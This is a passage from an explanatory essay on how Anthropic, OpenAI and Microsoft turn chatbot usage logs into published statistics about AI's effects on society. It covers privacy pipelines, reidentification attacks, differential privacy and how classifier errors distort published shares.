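# AI developers' published usage data as evidence about AI's effects on society

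## What developer usage telemetry is and who publishes it

Usage telemetry is the record that a company, or a device's operating system, automatically keeps of how people use a product. AI developers keep such records to bill customers, fix faults and catch abuse. Since early 2025, several have also used them to produce statistics about society, such as the share of conversations that concern work, the occupations whose tasks appear most often, and the countries that use AI heavily. The main series are the Anthropic Economic Index, OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT use (now a programme called Signals), and Microsoft's AI diffusion reports. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Microsoft makes the Windows operating system and sells its own AI products. "Publisher" here means the company that holds the logs, analyses them and releases the figures.

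When OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, it wrote that credible measurement of AI "becomes part of public infrastructure". That is a demanding but fair standard for the figures. People want to know whether the spread of AI is going well or badly while they can still do something about it. How much usage telemetry can help depends first on what the logs contain.

### What a log contains

When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the company's servers typically store the text of the request and the reply, the time, the account and its subscription plan, the model used, and an approximate location inferred from the network address. They also count tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Some accounts include the user's stated age. A consumer log does not include the user's occupation or income unless the user mentions them, and it does not record whether anyone cooked the dish.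 The text, time and location are still enough to produce some detailed statistics. Anthropic found in its June 2026 Index report that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. local time as on average.

What the developer can see also depends on the surface, meaning the way a person or program reaches the model. In a chat app, a person types and the model replies, so the log reads like a conversation. With a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a person may give a single instruction, after which the model reads files, runs programs and edits code, sometimes for hours. That log contains a little human text and a long record of the model's actions. With an API (application programming interface), a customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back. If a bank builds its help desk this way, the developer sees the bank's account and the text exchanged with the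 model, but usually doesn't know who the bank's customer is.

A developer's first-party API lets software call its models directly, rather than through a cloud reseller such as Amazon's Bedrock service. According to Anthropic (2026), its chat site, Claude.ai, captures consumer use, and its first-party API mostly captures business use.

Outsiders cannot reconstruct this data. Messages are encrypted between the user's device and the company's servers, so a statistics office or a rival developer cannot read them. Each developer sees only the use of its own products, so someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Claude at the office appears in two companies' logs as two unrelated people. Microsoft's software can register that a device opened an AI website or app, including a competitor's. Microsoft bases its national estimates on those visits and not on the text of conversations, so they cover more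 companies' products than a developer's own logs do, but with less detail about how people use them. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that "a handful of labs" hold the data on real-world interactions with AI and said it would be good if more of it were widely available.

To calculate a published percentage from stored text, a study first draws a sample. The sampling frame is the set of accounts and conversations that the study could have sampled. For Signals, the frame covers users on the individual ChatGPT plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), except those who declare an age under 18 or have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT only through her firm's enterprise account is therefore excluded, however heavily she uses it.

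Publishers then sort the data with a classifier, a model that assigns each conversation or message to a category. In these studies, the classifier is usually a language model following a written prompt. If a user asks for help making a letter to a landlord sound firmer, for example, the classifier might label the request "writing" and "not work". Classifiers also help protect privacy, because they let a publisher produce totals without its researchers reading the messages.

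Many of the work categories come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET lists reviewing prescriptions for accuracy as a pharmacist's task, so a conversation about checking a prescription can count as pharmacy work whether a pharmacist or a patient started it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people making the requests. Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people use the model. It calls the use automation when someone hands the model a task with little further input, such as pasting in a document and asking for a translation, and augmentation when the person works on the task with the model.

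### The three series

Anthropic started earliest, publishing its first Economic Index report in February 2025 and a second that March. Each release, or wave, has its own sample period and method. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 15, 2025, added a geographic breakdown and a first look at how firms use Anthropic's API. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on usage from November 2025 and introduced five "primitives", basic measures that Claude generates by answering set questions about transcripts: the skills involved, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy the user gives the model, whether the model succeeds, and whether the purpose is personal, educational or work. A fifth wave covered usage from February 2026.

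The June 2026 wave brought larger changes. Earlier waves each drew on seven days of data, but Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which allows analysis down to the hour. It also sorts the output of each conversation into more than 30 types. For this wave, it linked usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard was still dated June 26, 2026, but by late November the company's *Economics* page featured a separate analysis of how scientists use Claude, based on 207,000 research sessions.

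OpenAI followed on September 15, 2025 with *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a working paper that its economists wrote with David Deming of Harvard. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Signals, which turned the one-off study into a continuing programme with promised quarterly updates. OpenAI published *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) on June 30 and *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) on October 26. The October data divide consumers' work use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, and researchers can download them and match them against other economic statistics.

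Microsoft's series began in November 2025 with *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), which combined indices of frontier AI development, infrastructure and diffusion. Later waves track the diffusion figure, AI User Share, which is Microsoft's estimate of the share of a country's working-age people who use AI tools. Microsoft (2026) put the world figure at 15.1% for the first half of 2025 and 16.3% for the second. In May 2026, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gave 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the next wave, released on September 21, covered 147 economies and put the world figure at 18.8% for the second quarter. Microsoft has also issued a separate report with estimates for states and counties, *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

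| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI's ChatGPT studies and Signals | Microsoft's AI diffusion reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Claude conversations and API transcripts | ChatGPT conversations and messages | Use of AI websites and apps |
| Unit of count | Mostly the conversation or session | Mostly the message | The person aged 15 to 64, by estimate |
| Period | Seven-day samples at first, daily sampling in the June 2026 wave | Running series; the Signals launch charts begin in July 2024 | Half-years in 2025, quarters in 2026 |
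| Coverage | Chat, Cowork (an agent for office work), Claude Code, first-party API | Individual plans, with the exclusions above | 147 economies in the September 2026 wave |
| Release rhythm | Irregular, one to six months apart | Quarterly, by OpenAI's stated plan | Half-yearly, then quarterly |
| Release format | Report, dataset, dashboard | Research articles, dataset, dashboard | Report and country figures |

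The units row in the table shows what each developer's percentages are shares of. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If one person wrote a post each way at those medians, counting messages would give the chat 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session, while counting conversations would weight them equally. Microsoft's measure would count only that the person used AI. OpenAI's finding that roughly 30% of consumer ChatGPT usage is work-related therefore does not mean that 30% of users use it for work, or that work takes up 30% of the time people spend on it.

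Other sources of data on AI's effects have their own gaps and delays. Household surveys include people who never use AI and record their age, job and income, but they depend on respondents' memory and on what respondents take "AI" to mean, and results tend to arrive weeks or months after the interviews. Firm surveys cover whether a business uses AI and sometimes what for. The US Census Bureau runs one, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, on a two-week cycle, but the manager who fills it in may not know what the staff are doing. Labour statistics count jobs and pay but do not record whether AI contributed to a change. The headline US jobs numbers come out early in the following month, while detailed employment and wages by occupation take about a year. Usage logs record each use to the second, and a publisher could in principle report on it the next day, but they leave out everyone who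 is not a user. To describe how common AI was in American workplaces, Anthropic (2025) cited employees' own reports (40% use AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier), a figure that Claude's logs could not have supplied.

### What a society would want from an indicator

OpenAI's launch document for Signals describes how a government might use the data. Uneven growth in adoption across regions should, it suggests, shape where public investment goes, and growth in work-related use should affect priorities in training and labour-market policy. If AI seems to augment workers more than replace them, attention should shift towards productivity, mobility and the quality of work. These uses are sensible, but they all require more than an accurate count of usage. An indicator that could support them would need timeliness, coverage, comparability over time, a link to outcomes, and independence from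 those it reports on.

Timeliness should be an advantage of telemetry, but it is only partly one, because developers collect usage data immediately and publish it on their own schedules. Anthropic's January 2026 report described use from about two months earlier. Microsoft published its second-quarter figures twelve weeks after the end of June, a longer delay than that of the monthly jobs report. On November 12, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) still presented those figures to Korea Herald readers as current, although the usage behind them was between four and seven months old.

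Coverage is the range of people and uses that a figure could include. OpenAI's initial Signals release reflects only consumer use, and the company acknowledges that it probably underrepresents work done on enterprise accounts. This makes the release less useful to a government planning workforce training. Microsoft's coverage is much broader, but *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) repeats the company's caution that it is limited in some countries, especially Russia, Iran and parts of China.

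Usage figures can show a trend reliably only if they are measured the same way over time. Microsoft defines its share as people who used a generative AI product "during the reported period", and that period shrank from six months to three between the January and May 2026 reports. Taken literally, the definition gives an occasional user less time to be counted in the later figure, so the change would tend to understate growth. Anthropic rebuilt its data pipeline in 2026 because long-running agents had made chat transcripts an incomplete picture of how people use Claude. Keeping the old method would have kept the figures comparable but missed a growing part of the activity. Because the field changes so fast, developers will probably face this trade-off again.

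Judging whether AI use turns out well or badly requires linking usage data to outcomes. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. This is good evidence that people turned to Claude about their taxes, but it doesn't show whether their returns were correct, whether they saved money, or whether an accountant lost a client. Anthropic expects Claude's effects to be visible in economic aggregates such as employment and productivity as much as in its usage logs. An indicator does not have to measure those aggregates, but someone has to be able to link it to them by region, occupation or date.

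All three publishers sell AI, so these series start at a disadvantage on independence. The publishers hold the raw records, choose the questions, define the categories and decide what to release and when. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and a company may well be the most competent analyst of its own logs. But Anthropic has acknowledged that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers. If a publisher releases no figure on some harm, readers cannot tell whether it looked and found nothing, withheld what it found, or never looked.

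## How private conversations are turned into publishable totals

Publishers also have a good reason to hold data back, because people tell chatbots private things. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 5,000 raw Claude conversations for privacy, and about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. A company turns conversations like these into a publishable percentage through several steps, each of which discards information and so limits what the final figure can show.

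### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic Insights, formerly named Clio, is Anthropic's system for summarising large sets of conversations without showing analysts the raw text. It starts from a random sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues drew some samples by giving every conversation an equal chance of selection. They drew others by picking Claude's replies at random and taking the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations. A researcher then writes a question, such as what task the user wants done, and Claude answers it for each conversation. If the question has a fixed set of answers, the system counts how often each one occurs, as Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains. Open-ended answers go through a longer process.

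Suppose the owner of a bakery in a town of 3,000 people tells Claude that her head baker, whom she names, has developed asthma from flour dust. She asks for a new rota that keeps him out of the mixing room, and then asks whether she has to tell her insurer. At the end she mentions that she is thinking of selling the business.

First, a model extracts the answer to the researcher's question. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, with instructions to write at most two sentences and leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. It might write that the user wants to reorganise a small bakery's rota around an employee's asthma. This summary omits the baker's name and the town, as intended, but keeps the asthma. The insurer and the possible sale may well be missing too. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, the main fault they found was that summaries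 of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the requests.

Next, an embedding model turns the summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into *k* groups. It places *k* centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The bakery summary might go into a group of 140 summaries about staff rotas. Each summary goes into exactly one group, so this one can't also count as a conversation about health at work. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use it to estimate how much they could do without their activity showing up as a separate group.

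The system then deletes any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The account minimum stops one heavy user from forming a group alone. The rota group meets both minimums. But if k-means had put the bakery conversation in a group of nine about illness in small food businesses, the system would have deleted all nine, and the later stages would not include them.

A larger model then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each remaining group. It works from 50 summaries drawn at random from inside the group and 50 from just outside it, which help it describe what sets the group apart. The rota group has 140 summaries, so the odds are nearly two to one that the bakery's summary is not among the 50 drawn from inside. The name might be "Create and adjust staff schedules for small businesses", which also leaves out the asthma.

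Finally, another model grades the description for privacy on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes groups that fail. Claude sorts the remaining groups into broader ones, so the conversation may end up as a tiny part of a percentage labelled "business management".

Tamkin and colleagues report that the share of texts with private information fell from about 10% in the raw conversations to 1.5% in the summaries, and that none of the group descriptions scored 3 or below. Analysts see only the descriptions and counts, but a few authorised employees can open the records behind a group, for example to enforce Anthropic's usage rules.

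### OpenAI's fixed labels and clean room

OpenAI's economists chose a design with much less free text. For their main sample in *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) picked one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. An internal language model called Privacy Filter removed identifying details. Other models then labelled each message using lists that the researchers had fixed in advance, the longest of which has 333 categories of work activity. These models also received up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is hard to interpret on its own. No one on the research team read any messages, and the team's software did not display them.

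This method would drop the details about the bakery much sooner. The labels might be "work" and "specific information" if the random draw picked the owner's question about the insurer, or "not work" and "personal reflection" if it picked her remark about selling up.

Fixed labels leak less private information because the output can only be a category that somebody wrote beforehand. They are also much worse at revealing unanticipated uses, which go under "other" or into the nearest available category, while Anthropic's method can group such uses together and name them. Anthropic's staff used Clio this way to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Finding things nobody thought to ask about is very useful to a society that wants early notice of trouble, but it depends on the same free text that creates the privacy risk.

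OpenAI also wanted to compare use across occupations, which its logs do not record, so it matched about 130,000 users to job and education data from public sources. The matching took place in a data clean room, a secure computing environment where two parties can run agreed calculations on their combined data without either seeing the other's records. A committee of six co-authors had to approve every query that used the job data, and then the outside data partner had to approve the code. The partner approved only code whose results covered groups of at least 100 users. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of 99 anaesthesiologists, whom the output would either put in a "suppressed" category or include in a broader one such as "medical professionals".

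### What minimum group sizes do to the statistics

A minimum group size is a fixed number of people or conversations, so it affects small populations far more than large ones. For example, a publisher might sample a million conversations worldwide and release no figure based on fewer than 100.

| Country's share of the sample | Conversations sampled | Smallest share of the country's use that can appear |
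|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 20% |
| 0.009% | 90 | Nothing can appear |

A use gets its own figure in the largest country if it makes up one conversation in 2,000, but in the country with 500 conversations it has to make up one in five. Suppose 150 of those 500 are about writing, 120 are about programming, and 230 are spread over a dozen uses with fewer than 100 each. The publisher can release only the writing and programming counts. Writing is 30% of use there, but a reader who treats those two counts as the total will calculate 56%. If tutoring grows from 80 conversations to 120 in the next wave, it will look like a new use.

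Rare jobs disappear from the totals in the same way, and more of them are lost when a study combines several attributes. If OpenAI's 130,000 matched users were divided into 20 occupation groups, five levels of education and ten age bands, the 1,000 resulting cells would average 130 people each. Real populations are uneven, so many cells would fall below 100. Unusual uses are lost too, including most new harms, which tend to be rare at first, so the figures are least informative about new problems when a warning would be most useful.

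Minimums can also distort comparisons between the countries that meet them. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of image-making with its Gemini chatbot, ranked countries by how often users asked for particular features. It included only countries with more than 100 conversations showing the feature. Somalia came first for requests to change the lighting, at 28.4%, just ahead of Malaysia and India. Under that rule, a country with 400 sampled conversations enters the comparison only if more than a quarter of them ask about lighting. Countries with few sampled conversations therefore appear only if their rates are high.

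Larger samples would help, and they are cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running 100,000 conversations through Clio cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a publisher could afford to sample small countries much more heavily, up to the total number of conversations from each. However, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per group "substantially" in future studies with outside researchers, which will protect people better but hide more small groups.

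Suppressing a small count does not always hide it. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn something about an identifiable person.

### Testing the privacy claim

Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that Clio extracts only general patterns while "omitting private or sensitive details". Tamkin and colleagues are more careful in the 2024 paper, where they explain that a mathematical guarantee of privacy is hard to apply to a system that writes rich descriptions. They instead used several imperfect layers of protection and measured the result.

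In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to break all the layers at once on a local copy of Anthropic's system. They generated 100 synthetic medical conversations, added them one at a time to about 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat dataset, and tried to recover each patient's disease from the group descriptions. In up to 65% of cases the attacker could name the disease with confidence, and those answers were almost always right. Guessing from only the facts the attacker already had was correct 22% of the time.

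The 65% comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen models, which Clio's prompts were not designed for. With Claude models the figure was 17%. In a further test on Claude models, where the attacker knew five of the patient's symptoms instead of one, the rate of confident extraction fell as the number of conversations grew, from 26% with 1,000 to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's published analyses have typically used between several hundred thousand and a few million conversations.

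The attacker in these experiments has considerable advantages. It knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and has a list of the possible diseases. It also knows which models the system uses and, in the main tests, the minimum group size. It can add its own conversations to the pool and read the resulting descriptions. The experiments also always include the target's conversation in the sample. Anthropic samples at random from a very large volume of traffic, so the conversation a real attacker was looking for would usually not be in the sample.

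Another result from the same experiments seems more damaging. Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's privacy grader 163 group descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. The grader flagged none of them and gave the top mark to more than half, on the grounds that ages, genders and common symptoms are generic. Tamkin and colleagues had used the same kind of grader to show that private information fell to undetectable levels. It was 98% accurate on the 1,237 examples they checked, but the private details in those examples were things like names, addresses and financial information. Their result is therefore good evidence that Clio removes names and addresses, but much weaker evidence that it removes ordinary facts that identify someone only in combination.

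When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive content and tighter access. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic calls planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It argues that an attacker would not know the sampling dates or research question in advance, that the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling, and that staff review the descriptions before release. An outside audit failed to reidentify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they describe, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances may now know a study's design beforehand.

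Both positions are reasonable. A published description seems very unlikely to expose any particular user, but that is mostly because the attack is impractical, and it could become more practical as Anthropic gives more people access. Annamalai and colleagues think OpenAI's fixed labels make this kind of open-ended extraction unlikely. They suspect that rare combinations of labels could still identify people, but they have not tested this.

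### Formal guarantees and what they cost

Differential privacy offers a promise that does not depend on how clever or well informed the attacker is. It requires that adding or removing one record should hardly change what gets published. Write *M* for the whole procedure, *x* and *x′* for two datasets that differ by one conversation, and *E* for any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

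Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, often zero, and a smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, any given result is at most about 4% more likely with the bakery owner's conversation in the data than without it. The guarantee is very weak with ε = 10, because the result could then be about 22,000 times as likely.

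Procedures meet the guarantee by adding random noise. For a simple count, the noise is typically around 1/ε in either direction, so at ε = 0.1 it is about 10. That barely changes a count of 40,000, but a count of 40 might come out as 30 or 50. Small groups are again at a disadvantage, because their counts become unreliable.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a version of Clio with formal privacy guarantees at Google. It adds noise when it places the group centres and when it counts the groups. The model that writes the descriptions receives no conversation summaries, only a few keywords per group, chosen by noisy counts from a list drawn up beforehand. Liu and colleagues scored how many of the topics found by a pipeline without formal privacy also turned up in the private version. The score fell from 0.723 with the weakest protection they tried (ε = 10 in the clustering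 step) to 0.078 with the strongest (ε = 2), and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The private version lost breadth, but a language model acting as judge preferred its descriptions to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, but their tests could not show which.

*Urania* made the attack less effective. Even at ε = 25, which in theory gives very weak protection, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58–100%. Peter Kairouz of Google Research worked on both *Urania* and the attack on Clio, its competitor, but the weakness in the privacy grader exists regardless of who found it.

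Google has since used the method on real data. Tucker-Ray and colleagues analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04, far stricter than anything in Liu and colleagues' tests. Their analysis produced roughly 800 groups of about 2,600 conversations each, whereas the non-private pipeline in the *Urania* tests aimed for about 150 per group. A company with enough data can therefore offer a strict guarantee if it accepts coarse categories. Tucker-Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the noise makes precise comparisons impossible on some measures, such as the length and wording of prompts.

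Both Google studies protect single conversations, so a person's protection weakens with each conversation they add. For someone with 200 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes an effective ε of 8. *SHIP* (2026) also points out that most existing methods of this kind release each attribute separately. A reader could get noisy totals for nursing tasks and for Kenya, but not the figure for nursing tasks in Kenya that a government planning its training budget would probably want.

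### The cost to outside checking

These protections prevent anyone, including people with good reasons to try, from tracing a published figure back to individual conversations. An economist who doubts that a given share of conversations is really about work cannot read a few hundred of them to check. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying text. The outside researchers in its 2026 pilot also received only aggregates.

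Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's labelling, because the company published most of the prompts for it and the labels its models gave to 100,000 public WildChat messages. They cannot see how well the labelling works on ChatGPT's own traffic, where users may write differently. The findings on occupations are harder to check because the vendor deleted the job data when the study ended. Anyone who wanted to repeat that analysis, including OpenAI, would first have to assemble the data again.

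## How conversations are sorted into categories, and how errors distort the shares

Every published share comes from counting labels, and the three publishers would label the same request differently. Suppose a man whose father was just diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot for a week of low-carbohydrate dinners. The chatbot gives him a plan, he replies that his father hates fish, and it revises the plan.

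### One conversation under three schemes

Anthropic's best-known figures come from matching conversations to O*NET tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper for the first Economic Index report, introduced this method and used it to sort a million conversations from December 2024. Its version of O*NET had 19,530 task descriptions, too many for Claude to read at once, so the researchers had Claude arrange them in a tree, with 12 very broad tasks at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the original tasks at the bottom.

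A small Claude model first classifies each conversation by whether it "possibly" involves an occupational task. If so, Claude picks the best match from the 12 broad tasks, then from the roughly 40 tasks below that one, then from the roughly 40 O*NET tasks below that. This requires comparing about 100 options instead of nearly 20,000, but a wrong choice at the top rules out the right task at the bottom. Each conversation gets one task, even if several would fit. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three and got similar results. They then split each conversation evenly among all the occupations that list its task. If two occupations share a task, each gets half a conversation, even if one employs a hundred times as many people.

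The dinner plan would probably pass the screen and count towards dietitians, since Handa and colleagues list personal nutrition planning among the requests that map to dietitians' tasks.

Claude also chooses one of five labels for how the person worked with it. "Directive" (the user hands over the task) and "feedback loop" (the user mostly relays results, such as error messages) count as automation. "Task iteration" (the user refines the output), "learning" and "validation" (the user asks for a check of their own work) count as augmentation. The dinner plan conversation is labeled task iteration, and so counts as augmentation, because of the complaint about fish. If the father had liked fish, the conversation would have ended after one request and counted as automation.

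In January 2026, Anthropic added nine more classifiers to produce its five primitives. Claude estimates, for example, how long the task would take a person without AI, how many years of education someone would need to understand the request, and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much freedom the user gave the model. This freedom, or autonomy, is separate from automation, since a user who asks for a paragraph to be translated into French hands over the whole task but leaves the model little to decide.

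OpenAI's classifiers label individual messages by whether they are likely to be part of someone's work, which of 24 topics they belong to, and whether the user is Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting some output) or Expressing (neither). Chatterji and colleagues then combine the 24 topics into seven groups. The boundaries between categories are fine. For example, a request for advice on recovering from a sports injury is Asking, but a request for a recovery plan that the user could print out is Doing.

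In a 2025 study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, Tomlinson and colleagues labelled the user's goal and the AI's action separately, both as O*NET work activities. When someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, the user's goal is a repair and the AI's action is teaching. Anthropic and OpenAI each label only one of these. Anthropic's 2025 prompt told Claude to identify the task the assistant performed, while OpenAI labels the activity the user is engaged in. Both companies publish figures in O*NET terms, but their labels could link the same conversation to different jobs.

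The table gives the labels that the dinner plan would probably receive.

| Scheme | Likely label | A small change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: O*NET task | A dietitian's task | The screen finds no occupational task |
| Anthropic: collaboration | Task iteration (augmentation) | No second request: directive (automation) |
| Anthropic: purpose | Personal | The man is a paid carer and mentions it: work |
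| OpenAI: topic | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | A request for one recipe: cooking and recipes |
| OpenAI: intent | Doing | "What should he eat?": Asking |
| Microsoft: user's goal and AI's action | Planning meals; advising on diet | The man writes the plan and asks for comments: the AI's action becomes reviewing |

### How the companies tested their labels

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They used conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets its researchers read those. They judged the label acceptable for 95.3% of conversations at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of O*NET tasks. "Acceptable" is a fairly lenient standard, since a rater may approve a plausible task without noticing a better one among thousands. The sample is also small enough that, from sampling error alone, the true rate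 for O*NET tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 91%.

The task labels did much worse in another test by Handa and colleagues. They had Clio group 2.8 million conversations by what users requested, matched whole groups to O*NET tasks, and compared the resulting shares with those from labelling conversations one at a time. For broad occupational categories, such as "computer and mathematical", the two methods correlated at 0.95 or better, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The two samples covered different weeks and followed different exclusion rules, so labelling errors do not account for all of the gap. Handa and colleagues attribute the gap largely to near-duplicates in O*NET, which has separate entries for troubleshooting network problems and for initial debugging, for example. Claims about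 a single task therefore need more caution than claims about computing work as a whole, which are fairly safe.

Labeling errors could distort one of the most quoted findings of the 2025 paper, that about 36% of occupations use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. A task counted as used if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts were assigned to it. If 14% of the labels were wrong, a million conversations would include 140,000 mislabeled ones, and 15 of those, from at least five accounts, would be enough to make an unused task look used. Assigning only one task to each conversation can make a used task look unused, because any other tasks in the conversation are dropped. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

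For the collaboration label, the raters agreed that Claude had chosen the best of the five options in 90.7% of 150 conversations. Confusing "learning" with "validation" doesn't affect the published split between augmentation and automation, since both count as augmentation. But if every error moved a conversation from the same group to the other, each group's share would be off by about nine points. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that augmentation had overtaken automation on Claude.ai, at 52% to 45%, after trailing by about two points in August 2025. Labelling errors could easily produce a two-point lead. Errors that stay the same from one sample to the next would mostly cancel out of the trend, but Anthropic had also changed the model that does the labelling.

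Anthropic tested the new primitives against one human researcher's ratings on a small set of feedback conversations, and used internal and synthetic data to test them for the API. It kept the classifiers that were "directionally accurate", meaning, for example, that tasks with higher education scores do tend to be more complex. It warned that none of the measures is exact. Directional accuracy is good enough for ranking tasks or countries, but much less so for taking a percentage at face value.

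OpenAI compared its classifiers with human labels on WildChat, a public chat dataset. Chatterji and colleagues report that the model's labels correlate highly with those that people assign from the same prompt. But according to a commentary on the Thoughtful Technologist blog, the comparison used only 149 conversations, and the human annotators often disagreed with one another. They probably disagreed more about a conversation's topic than about whether it was for work, because the 24 topics overlap while the work label is a yes or no. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their categories often concern the user's intention, which nobody observes directly.

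WildChat users can differ greatly from ordinary ones. A separate paper, also called *How people use ChatGPT*, estimates that WildChat overstates the share of programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample. Anthropic also used WildChat to test its definitions for a study of 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, and revised them until Claude and human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time.

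Agreement rates can also make a classifier look better than it is. If a category makes up 10% of conversations, a classifier that never assigned it would still agree with a perfect human labeller 90% of the time. Readers need separate error rates for how often the classifier misses conversations that belong in the category and how often it includes ones that don't.

### When a model grades its own work

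The labels for success and time saved are the least reliable, because the log rarely contains enough evidence to check them. Claude graded its own work as successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API requests in November 2025. Suppose Claude wrongly lists an ingredient as low in carbohydrate when writing a low-carbohydrate dinner plan. When Claude later grades the transcript, it is likely to repeat the error and mark the plan a success. Random grading mistakes would largely average out over a million conversations, but mistakes of this kind all raise the success rate, especially on subjects where the model is least accurate.

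The grade also depends on what Claude can see. Anthropic suggests that Claude.ai conversations may score higher than API ones because users can clarify and correct course. But each API record contains only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so Claude may also be marking unfinished work as failed. A similar problem affects comparisons between topics. Claude graded 78% of requests about managing personal life as successful, against 61% for software development. Software may be harder, as Anthropic argues, but its failures are also easier to detect. Users often paste in the error message when their code crashes, and there is no equivalent message for a bad dinner plan.

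OpenAI instead measures quality with a classifier that looks for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025, it rated more than four interactions good for every one it rated bad. This is better evidence than a model's rating of its own work, but a user who is pleased with a wrong answer still counts as satisfied. The pattern across topics resembles Anthropic's. Chatterji and colleagues found 2.7 good interactions per bad one for technical help and more than seven for self-expression, where there is often no wrong answer for the user to notice.

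Claude also estimated that the average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with AI, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Anthropic supports these estimates by citing a correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual time taken on software engineering tasks. But the correlation would be the same if every estimate were twice as high as it should be, while the calculated hours saved would be wrong. This is a serious weakness in any productivity estimate based on them. The comparison also assumes that the person would have done the task without AI. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a week of dinners might never have planned them otherwise, in which case the chatbot saved no time, though the plan may still have been useful.

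### What error rates do to a share

A simple formula shows how labelling errors change a published percentage. Let *p* be the true share of conversations in a category. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the proportion of real cases that the classifier catches, and specificity, *Sp*, is the proportion of other conversations that it correctly leaves out. The measured share *q* consists of the real cases it catches plus the false alarms:

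*q* = *p* · *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

If 10% of conversations belong to a category and the classifier detects it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the published share will be 13.5%. That is about a third too high, even though both accuracy figures look respectable. In every 100 conversations, the classifier correctly includes 9 of the 10 that belong and wrongly includes 5% of the other 90, which adds 4.5.

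Anyone who knows the two rates can work backwards:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

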